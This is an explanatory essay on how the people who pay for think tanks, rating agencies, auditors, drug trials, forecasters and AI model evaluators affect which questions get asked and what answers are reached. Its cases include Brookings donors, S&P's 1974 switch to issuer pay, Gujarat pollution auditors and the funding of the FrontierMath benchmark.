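*The Washington Post* reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office at a lower rank, with a smaller budget. Yet the Department of Defense (2026) still described both the office and the director's post as disestablished in its August 2026 list of senior officials. Both may be right, because the list covers high-ranking positions and a downgraded office might no longer qualify. The new office has to work within Hegseth's priorities, so it may struggle to study threats they leave out.

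Think tanks also lost income when Hegseth canceled the contracts. Those that wanted to keep studying the same subjects had to find other clients, and arms manufacturers are among the most likely.

### What corporate donors received

In 2016 *The New York Times* and the New England Center for Investigative Reporting published an investigation of corporate money at think tanks. The reporters had thousands of pages of internal memos and correspondence, many of them from the Brookings Institution in Washington. Donors normally see such papers but the public doesn't, so they are better evidence of donor influence than a comparison of donor lists and conclusions.

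| Donor | Think tank | Amount | What the think tank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, a bank | Brookings | $15.5 million | Ran a joint project on trade and city economies, with events that promoted the bank's name |
| Hitachi, a conglomerate | Brookings | $1.8 million over a decade | Reviewed its US marketing strategy and held events with federal officials |
| Lennar, a home builder | Brookings | $400,000 | Promoted its San Francisco development and made one of its executives a senior fellow |
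| Huntington Ingalls, a shipbuilder | Hudson Institute | $100,000 | Published a report in favor of more aircraft carriers |
| General Atomics, a drone maker | Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | Tens of thousands of dollars | Published a report in favor of easier drone exports |
| FedEx, a delivery company | Atlantic Council | $20,000 | Published a report in favor of a transatlantic trade deal |

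The donors' apparent benefits do not closely match the amounts they gave. FedEx gave $20,000, a small sum for a company that size, and the Atlantic Council was planning how to launch the report with members of Congress months before its staff had finished it. JPMorgan gave $15.5 million, and its contract left Brookings in control of the conclusions. A large donor may also want something other than a say in the conclusions, such as publicity. According to an internal Brookings memo from 2014, more than 100 media reports covered the project's events, and 90% of them mentioned JPMorgan.

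The Huntington Ingalls case shows what a company can gain from a think tank's name. Bryan McGrath, a former naval officer, first offered to write the company a study of carriers as a private expert, for a fee, but it declined. It agreed to pay after he joined Hudson and helped start a center on sea power there. "A think tank has more prestige," McGrath explained. Since he would have written the study either way, and had always favored carriers, the company was probably paying for Hudson's reputation.

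Hudson paid McGrath only if he raised money for his own research. An equally good analyst who thought carriers would soon be obsolete would have needed to find someone willing to fund that view, and no company profits from building fewer carriers. The report went to Congress without disclosing that Huntington Ingalls, which builds carriers, had helped fund it. Hudson's chief operating officer called the omission a mistake, and the institute added the disclosure months later.

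The CSIS case also shows why influence on policy is hard to prove. The State Department eased its rules on drone exports about a year after the report came out and approved a sale by General Atomics, but the industry and others had been asking for the same change. The department said it had heard many opinions and made its own decision.

The think tanks denied that donors controlled their work. Brookings said that it shared goals with its donors, such as reviving cities, and had promoted similar projects by developers who gave it nothing. It also provided reports that challenged Hitachi's position. CSIS said that it did not lobby and that it relied on its scholars' independent conclusions. The investigation acknowledged that most of Brookings's reports and events had no obvious link to a corporate donor. But Martin Indyk, Brookings's executive vice president, admitted that the Lennar executive's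 fellowship had created the appearance of a conflict of interest. Brookings did not renew it, and stopped accepting anonymous corporate gifts.

The type of funding also mattered. Brookings distinguished between unrestricted gifts, which it could spend on any research, and gifts for a topic the donor cared about. Its managing director, Kimberly Churches, missed the era when philanthropists said, "Here is $1 million; spend it how you wish." Donations to its program on cities, where most of the disputed projects were, grew from $4.3 million in 2005 to $12.5 million in 2013, nearly a fifth of what Brookings spent on all its programs that year. Growth like this can lead a think tank to publish more on subjects that interest banks and builders, even if none of its scholars change their views.

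### Foreign governments and nuclear weapons

Foreign governments give money to Washington think tanks for some of the same reasons. In 2014 *The New York Times* counted at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies or officials that had given to 28 large American research organizations since 2011. Qatar had promised Brookings $14.8 million over four years. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at Brookings's center in Doha, Qatar's capital, told the *Times* that he was told in his job interview that he could not criticize the Qatari government in his papers. Brookings said that its scholars were independent. Ali's account alone does not establish that Brookings had such a policy, but an instruction like this affects papers before anyone drafts them, so readers could not detect it in a published report.

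In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who worked together at Sciences Po in Paris, looked for such effects. They examined the funding of leading foreign policy think tanks and found that many took money from companies that make nuclear weapons, or from governments that have these weapons or rely on them for protection. They also interviewed grant managers and current and former think tank staff who work on nuclear policy.

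Their interviews pointed to three kinds of influence. Donors occasionally tried to block or alter work directly. More often, analysts avoided arguments they thought would upset a funder, without anyone asking them to. Organizations were also more likely to hire and keep people whose views fitted the available funding. Self-censorship matters most for foresight. An analyst who doubts that nuclear deterrence will hold until 2060 might instead write an accurate paper about missile numbers in 2035, a safer subject.

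The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers spoke to a small group of people they had chosen. Many interviewees needed anonymity to talk freely, so outsiders can't check their accounts. People who left a think tank after a dispute may be more willing to describe pressure, while those who feel comfortable there may not notice it. The study also has no comparison group of analysts with similar opinions but different funders. Egeland and Pelopidas are critical of mainstream nuclear policy, and Pelopidas's research program refuses money from parties with a stake in nuclear weapons, so they had reasons to look for this problem. But self-censorship is very difficult to observe without interviews, because what analysts leave out never gets written.

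### How many think tanks name their donors

*Big Ideas and Big Money* (Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout, 2025) is the most useful recent count of funding disclosure by think tanks. It uses funding data from 2019 to 2023 for the 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks.

| Disclosure | Think tanks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | 18% |
| Partial | 23 | 46% |
| None | 18 | 36% |

They found more than $110 million from foreign governments and more than $34 million from large Pentagon contractors. The true totals must be higher, since 18 of the 50 think tanks disclosed nothing and others named only some donors or gave amounts as ranges. The US government gave about $1.5 billion, far more than the other two sources, but almost all of it went to RAND. Most of the other think tanks depend on different funders.

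Freeman and Cleveland-Stout work for the Quincy Institute, which argues for a less military foreign policy and was founded with money from the financier George Soros and the industrialist Charles Koch. They therefore have a view about arms makers' influence, but anyone can repeat their count because it uses information that think tanks publish about themselves.

A donor list on a website, however complete, doesn't show whether a shipbuilder that gave money to an institute paid for its report on ships. The Hudson report would have misled readers even if the institute's annual list had included Huntington Ingalls, because few readers look up the list. Readers can use the information much more easily if it appears in the report itself.

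### RAND's money from Open Philanthropy

Foundations and rich donors usually don't sell ships or need an export license, but they often care strongly about a particular future. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives away money that comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. One of its causes is preventing catastrophes from advanced AI and engineered diseases.

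In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $15.5 million for work on emerging technology, mostly AI and biosecurity. That was probably less than a twentieth of RAND's income that year, but a large sum for a new field. Open Philanthropy left some of the spending to the discretion of Jason Matheny, RAND's president. RAND's early Air Force contract gave it similar freedom, although here the donor was trusting a particular person.

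Matheny's views were well known. In 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, and he later ran IARPA and founded a technology policy center at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. The foundation could expect him to take catastrophic risks seriously without being asked.

*Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped the White House draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including a requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. Critics told *Politico* that Open Philanthropy's money was leading Washington to worry about AI catastrophes and neglect existing harms, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Some added that rules designed around catastrophe could favor the leading AI labs over smaller competitors. Moskovitz had invested in one of those labs, Anthropic, and until that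 month Matheny was a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

RAND answered that its staff had given officials the expertise they asked for, that it studied many kinds of AI risk, and that its research standards kept funders from deciding its conclusions. There is some evidence for the last point. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) found that teams planning a fictional attack did no better with the language models of the time than with the internet alone, which is not the result a funder seeking alarming findings would have wanted.

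That study doesn't settle the critics' main complaint, which was about the choice of subject. RAND studied whether AI could help someone kill many thousands of people, when it could have put the same effort into whether AI would unfairly deny people loans. Even a null result keeps officials talking about the first question. However, the grants added to RAND's budget and did not take money from its studies of schools or health care. They may have diverted some staff time, and the work they funded certainly competed for the attention of officials, who can read only so many reports.

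The episode is easier to examine than most of the corporate cases because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and RAND publishes most of its reports. It also shows that a donor with no product to sell can still affect which futures a think tank studies. Whether this influence is a problem depends partly on whether the donor is right about the danger, which can't be determined by a rule about funding.

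### If the donors only pay people who already agree

Think tanks mainly defend themselves by arguing that donors choose organizations that already share their views, and much of the evidence fits this. McGrath favored carriers before Huntington Ingalls paid him, and said that Hudson would refuse to write against sea power if a company asked. Matheny was interested in extinction sixteen years before the RAND grants. Kahn and Schwartz were optimists before companies paid to hear them. Anyone who assumes that money produced the match between a think tank's donors and its conclusions will often be wrong, because the views came first.

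The defense that donors choose think tanks that already agree with them explains less well what happened after the donors had chosen. Huntington Ingalls received regular briefings and could suggest changes to early drafts. McGrath said he had not accepted all of its suggestions, which implies that he accepted some. A donor who only wanted to support an ally would have had less need to read the drafts. If Ali's account is right, Brookings's Doha center did more than pick people who admired Qatar. And a think tank that agrees with its donor today may find it hard to change its position later, once it has hired staff with the donor's money.

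Donors could change which futures the public hears about without ever touching a draft. Suppose twenty analysts can write competently about the navy of 2045. Ten expect aircraft carriers to remain worth their price, and ten expect missiles to make them too vulnerable. With general funds, each analyst can write one report every two years, so each side publishes about five a year. A shipbuilder then gives the first ten enough money to write a report every year. The public now gets ten reports a year in favor of carriers and five against, so two-thirds of the reports favor carriers although the analysts remain evenly split.

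This bias is harder to detect than the suppression of finished studies. A list of everything the shipbuilder commissioned would show ten reports, all published. Nobody paid for the missing reports, so a reader could notice the gap only by asking the other ten analysts what they would have written.

Rival donors can correct some of this bias. A company that makes anti-ship missiles might pay for the opposite case, and several funders with conflicting interests can give the public a better picture than one. But some conclusions have no obvious funder. Rachel Stohl, a researcher at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, tried to raise money for research on military drones and recalled a possible backer telling her, "We are not interested in funding something that says drones are bad." A drone maker gains a great deal from each sale, while the people who might be harmed by drones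 in a future war are scattered across many countries and don't yet know who they are.

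## What do experiments and natural experiments show about who pays?

Lawyers choose expert witnesses much as donors choose think tanks, by looking for someone who probably agrees with them. When opposing experts disagree in court, an observer can't tell whether the fees changed their opinions or the lawyers picked experts who already held those opinions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem by staging a fake case review.

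Murrie and a colleague, Marcus Boccaccini, gave experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard scales that estimate how likely a sex offender is to reoffend. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of files, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Weeks later, they returned, met a real lawyer and scored the offenders. All 108 experts in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* read the same files, but the researchers had led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

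The prosecution's experts tended to see a higher risk of reoffending than the defense's did. Murrie had expected some gap, but UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* quotes him as saying "the difference was more than we were expecting."

A risk score is a forecast, so this is one of the closest experiments to paid foresight. The researchers assigned each expert to a side, so the lawyers' choice of experts can't explain the gap. But experts on both sides were paid, so the experiment measured the effect of working for one side, including talking to its lawyer, more than the effect of a fee. It also doesn't show which group's scores were more accurate.

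Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores to let them compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not see the bias in themselves. The academics in the LSE survey who said they had given way only on wording may also have been sincere but wrong.

### Standard & Poor's changes its clients

A bond rating is also a forecast, because it grades how likely a company is to repay its bond. The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. In the terms used for foresight organizations, S&P's funding moved from its readers to the assessed parties.

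Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four years between the two switches as a natural experiment, an event that no researcher arranged but that separates cause from coincidence. They compared S&P's grade for each bond with Moody's grade for the same bond, using bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. The comparison was needed because S&P's grades might have risen after 1974 if companies had become safer. If a company or the whole economy became safer, both agencies' grades should improve. Moody's had already switched, so its incentives stayed the same throughout.

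Until July 1974, S&P graded the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterward its grades rose until they matched Moody's. The general state of the economy can't explain this, but a change inside S&P could, such as its managers deciding that year that their standards were too strict.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether S&P had loosened its standards generally by looking at which bonds benefited. S&P raised its grades only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A general loosening should have raised the other bonds' grades too.

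The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, the same as moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this reduced the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a bond of about $51 million. No single rating would have looked scandalous, and someone reading only S&P's reports could not have noticed the rise.

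This is the cleanest recorded case of an assessor changing its client base, but it covers only one company's switch, more than fifty years ago. S&P also chose when to switch, so it may have changed other things at the same time.

### Did paying customers give better information?

An issuer that pays for a rating may also tell the agency more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues from the same two switches that this happened. When an agency paid by issuers gave a company a higher grade than one paid by investors did, the company tended to be more profitable later. Agencies also predicted default relatively better and earlier once issuers paid them. On this reading, S&P's grades rose because it had learned favorable information about the companies it rated.

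Both studies find that grades rose, but they disagree about whether the companies deserved the higher grades. The rise for weaker companies could reflect either better information or pressure, since private information probably matters most when a company's finances are shaky. The rise for bonds with higher fees is easier to explain by pressure. Both effects could also have occurred together, since an agency that knows its clients better can rank them more accurately and still grade all of them slightly too high.

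Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies, but did not default less often. If long relationships only gave the agency better information, the companies with better ratings should have defaulted less. The benefit was also larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to press for a better rating. Relationship length was not randomly assigned, so the study's design is weaker than that of the 1974 comparison, but its findings make it less likely that better information alone explains the higher ratings.

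Charging investors does not remove the problem, because investors also have preferences. Regulators let some of them hold less capital against bonds with good ratings, so an investor may want a bond that has a high rating and also pays high interest. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020), Nima Fazeli found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

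Owners can matter too. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied the decade after Moody's sold shares to the public, when two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of it. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave better grades to companies in which the two shareholders had important investments, and the advantage grew with the size and length of the investment. Neither shareholder had to order a rating for this to happen. A foresight organization's list of clients would miss this influence, just as it would miss the power of a parent company or a large donor on the board.

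### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence, because researchers there changed how auditors were paid at randomly chosen plants and then measured the plants' actual pollution. Since 1996 the state had required plants that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, took readings and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

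But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the others.

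- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

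The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings mostly fell just under the limit.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
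| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely put 29% of readings within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though some dishonesty remained, as the table shows.

In the trial's second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported higher pollution when the pool paid them than when the plant did, so the new system did not work only by attracting more honest firms. One version of this comparison, which also adjusted for the engineers' readings, was too imprecise to be conclusive.

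Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change relative to the spread among plants, and most of the drop was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system inflated this estimate, and limiting their influence cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely moved, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. Those plants had the most to fear, since the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small violations. Honest reports probably changed the plants' behavior only because the regulator was prepared to punish the violations they revealed.

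Duflo and colleagues could not test the four changes separately. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when it began. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat readings, and an auditor would still profit from being known as lenient if assignment were not random. Two years may also be too short for plants and engineers to find ways around the system.

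This design would be hard to apply in full to foresight. Donors could easily pay into a pool that assigns studies to think tanks, but nobody can check a claim about 2050 ten days later. Without any check on accuracy, a pool would remove the client's influence over the author but also leave the author free to be careless. The design fits short-term forecasts better, such as the yearly questions in IARPA's tournament, because someone can score them.

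### Drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsors. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited clinical trials published after 2018. The study found that 68% had industry funding and that these trials typically favored the sponsor, though the researchers cautioned that this does not prove bias.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review last updated in 2017 by the medical research network Cochrane, pooled 75 papers comparing trials paid for by drug and device makers with other trials. Company trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 company trials would. The conclusions of company trials also matched their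 results less often, though only six papers measured this.

The company trials did about as well as the others on random assignment and on keeping track of patients, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who receives which treatment. A quality checklist would therefore not have revealed the difference. The review rated its evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

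These comparisons do not show that funding biases results, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, while public funders test more doubtful ones. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials in which different sponsors tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives. Any real advantage of one drug over another should appear whoever pays.

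Across the 509 trials, a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. MedPath's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three others. Three trials are too few to prove much on their own, so the result rests on the whole collection.

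Most of the effect came from selective publication. Oostrom told ScienceBlog that manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when their drug looked better, that this pattern was weaker for other funders, and that including unpublished trials reduced the gap. Registering trials publicly before they start also seems to help, because people can then see which ones were never published.

### Forecasters who need attention

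Economic forecasting is closer to foresight than drug trials are, but the payer's effect on it is less obvious. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) starts with a model in which employers want both accuracy, which helps them plan, and publicity, which goes to the forecaster who turns out to be exactly right and is shared if there are several.

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth next year has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If employers care only about accuracy, everyone should forecast 2%. Now suppose employers care only about publicity, which is worth $100,000 in total and is shared equally by the forecasters who turn out to be right. If all 100 say 2%, each can expect half of $1,000, or $500. Someone who switches to 3% can expect a quarter of the whole $100,000, or $25,000. Forecasters keep switching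 until 50 say 2%, 25 say 1% and 25 say 3%. Each then expects $1,000 and nobody gains by switching, so their published forecasts differ even though they all believe the same thing.

The model implies that forecasters whose employers most need publicity will stray furthest from the average forecast. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, made by 129 organizations between 1976 and 1995. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mostly advise their own managers, differed from the average by 0.37 percentage points, while independent forecasters, who have to market themselves, differed by 0.82. Banks also stayed close to the average.

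The independents had the largest errors because their forecasts were bold. Of 38 forecasters with long records, only one beat the average over the whole period. Four beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none beat it in both.

The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the average, and less than 1% of the variation in whether they were too high or too low. Industrial companies did not consistently predict stronger growth than banks or consultants. The type of employer therefore seems to have affected how unusual a forecast was, but not how optimistic it was.

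That is weak evidence that employers never affect optimism, because almost every firm in the survey benefits from growth, so the survey offered few opposing interests to compare. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, which found that exchange rate forecasts leaned toward whatever would help the forecaster's employer. Importers and exporters want the currency to move in opposite directions, which makes the bias much easier to see.

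The forecasters were not randomly assigned to employers, either. An economist who enjoys bold predictions may be more likely to start a consulting firm. Some errors also have nothing to do with careers. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* documents that individual forecasters revise their predictions too much when news arrives, and that people who don't call themselves professionals do the same, though they presumably have less publicity to gain.

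Forecasters' own politics can matter as well. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) summarizes a study by Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert, who matched forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to their party affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters, and their forecasts were less accurate than under Democratic presidents. The study found no such gap for inflation or unemployment. A client that wanted an optimistic growth forecast could get one through its choice of forecaster, without applying any pressure.

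### Which is better established, the effect on answers or on questions?

The evidence that payers affect answers is better. Murrie's experiment and the Gujarat trial both assigned assessors to different clients without letting the clients choose them. Oostrom compared judgments of the same drugs, and Jiang and colleagues compared judgments of the same bonds. The bond result has a serious rival explanation, but the studies have quite different weaknesses and their results agree.

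Many studies have examined how funders affect which questions get researched, but almost none are experiments. Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney (2018) reviewed 36 articles on how corporate money affects research agendas. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and found that industry tends to favor research on products and activities that can be sold. Seven examined internal company documents and found that companies promoted topics that supported their legal and political positions. Ten used surveys and interviews with researchers.

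*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes one of Fabbri's own studies, which found that 40% of the research projects food companies sponsored looked at lack of exercise and 10% at highly processed food. This fits the suspicion that the companies want people to blame obesity on laziness. But exercise is a popular research subject anyway, so the evidence would be more persuasive with the same figures for projects without company money.

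Even a comparison like that could mislead. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out that most studies look only for direct links, such as a company's contract with a university. Industry may also influence researchers who never took its money, for instance if they choose topics that their field already considers important. Funded and unfunded researchers would then look similar, and a study would wrongly conclude that money made no difference.

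Weaker evidence doesn't mean a smaller effect, and some of the bias in answers may begin with the question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even when such trials are reported honestly, doctors can't learn from them whether a competitor's drug works better.

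Researchers could cheaply test whether the client affects which questions a foresight team asks. They could give similar teams the same broad subject, such as the future of cities, tell half of them that a property developer was paying and the other half that a ministry was, and compare the questions each team proposed. Until someone does this, the strongest evidence from foresight is the histories of RAND, SRI and the Institute for the Future, where the questions changed with the clients but many other things changed too.

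### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

Assessors need credibility to sell their work, which should limit how far they favor clients. Some evidence supports this. Duflo and colleagues found in related work that auditors known for accuracy earned somewhat higher fees, even in Gujarat's corrupt market. The improvement in default predictions after issuers began to pay, if it is real, also suggests that rating agencies wanted to stay credible. Investors seem to notice some of the bias. In Mählmann's study, they demanded a discount on bonds from companies with long relationships with their rating agency, and gave less weight to those companies' ratings.

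But the customer who pays may value a different reputation than readers do. Under the old Gujarat system, an auditor could win business by being known as lenient. The regulator, who needed the truth, already thought the reports were useless and mostly filed them without acting. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large firms, but they note that even very concentrated markets in the United States did not keep reporting reliable without oversight. They cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

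Removing the incentive to please clients may not be enough to make an assessor accurate. Between July 2007 and June 2009, almost nobody issued new subprime mortgage bonds, so S&P had no new fees to win by keeping its old subprime ratings high. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, an undated article on stories.finance, argues from those two years that an agency with no reason to inflate ratings may still lack the ability to rate accurately. However, an agency may also defend old ratings to avoid admitting that it was wrong, which weakens the argument. In that case, concern for its reputation would make its ratings worse.

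Publicity can have a similar effect on forecasters. In Laster and colleagues' model, forecasters gain recognition by being right once when others were wrong, so those who want recognition make forecasts they consider unlikely. Newspapers and newsletters encourage this by celebrating each year's most accurate forecaster without criticizing the worst.

Reputation depends on readers finding out who was right. An engineer could check a Gujarat smokestack in days, and bond investors learn about defaults within years, but the author of a study of 2050 may have retired before anyone can judge it. Until then, readers tend to rely on things like famous clients and a good story about the past, such as Shell's account of the 1973 oil shock.

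## Who pays for evaluations of AI models, and on what terms?

Groups that test AI models get quicker feedback than people who write about 2050. If an evaluator reports that a model can't do something and users show the next month that it can, the mistake is public. But evaluators also need access to the product itself, which few think tanks have ever needed from a donor. The AI lab decides who may test a model before release, read its unedited reasoning, or see records of what went wrong inside the company.

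### Money from donors, models from the labs

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, takes no money from AI labs. It reports that its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. METR now also refuses donations from employees of the leading labs. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier wrote that METR would accept gifts from lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She listed this policy among METR's conflicting incentives, along with the free model access that labs provided.

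METR still gets free use of AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free tokens, the units in which labs measure usage. METR spends the tokens on its own research and engineering as well as on evaluations, so the labs cover some of its running costs.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, takes money from labs. Its *Our funding* page lists its larger donations and contracts. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that paid for much of RAND's work on AI, gave about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in donations with a stated amount since 2022, or 96%. The page also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as clients. Google DeepMind and xAI had Epoch evaluate their models. The page omits what each client paid, so a reader can't tell how much Epoch would lose if one of them left.

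Epoch says that before taking a contract, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence and whether the public will see the work. It also tries to charge at least as much as a consultant would, to avoid subsidizing its clients. It invests part of its funds in chip and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. This may be a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures.

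Commercial testers depend on the industry more directly. LMArena, which grew out of a university project, runs a leaderboard based on votes by people who compare answers from two unnamed models. In 2025 researchers led by Shivalika Singh of Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that labs could keep disappointing scores private. LMArena disputed parts of the study. If 27 versions were equally good and differed in score only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. This would happen even if every vote were honest, and readers of the leaderboard could not detect it.

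### FrontierMath

Epoch AI wanted a mathematics test that would stay hard for AI models, and writing one was expensive. It approached several funders and made an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract let Epoch test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. But Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with anyone else or to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

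Epoch asked for permission to name its sponsor before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but did not get it in time. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most thought only Epoch would use them, according to a LessWrong post summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

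On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI had given Epoch permission to disclose its support, and Epoch added a line to its paper thanking the company for its "support in creating the benchmark." Epoch did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

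In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell them. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had not answered when asked whether it had used the problems to train o3.

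Epoch then published a fuller account. The contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI, but not from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so some of the silence was Epoch's own choice or carelessness. The LessWrong post said that the mathematicians as a group had not been told about the funding, while Epoch wrote that "many" were unaware.

Epoch also clarified the status of the holdout set, the problems kept back so that it could check OpenAI's scores. Besiroglu had written as if the set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed the o3 score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had used the holdout set. In its statement, Epoch said that it was "finalizing" a set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced its score in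 December, nobody outside the company could check it.

Testing a model on 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks can reveal large-scale cheating but not small advantages. Suppose OpenAI has the solutions to 250 other problems, and the model can honestly solve a quarter of the problems in each group. Its scores on the two groups will typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance alone (the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250) is 0.067). Scores of 50% on the 250 and 25% on the 50 would therefore look very suspicious, but scores of 30% and 25% would not, even if leaked solutions explained the whole gap.

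A lab could also keep its promise not to train on the problems and still run several experimental models on the benchmark to decide which one to develop further. OpenAI could do this as often as it liked, while its competitors had to ask Epoch. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. Epoch used an updated set of problems, and OpenAI had probably given the version it tested itself more computing power, so the gap between their scores doesn't show that anyone cheated.

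Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both to the public. OpenAI remained a client, and in 2026 it paid Epoch for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for software to check answers to a new set of unsolved problems. Epoch lists both jobs on its website.

### Who approves METR's reports

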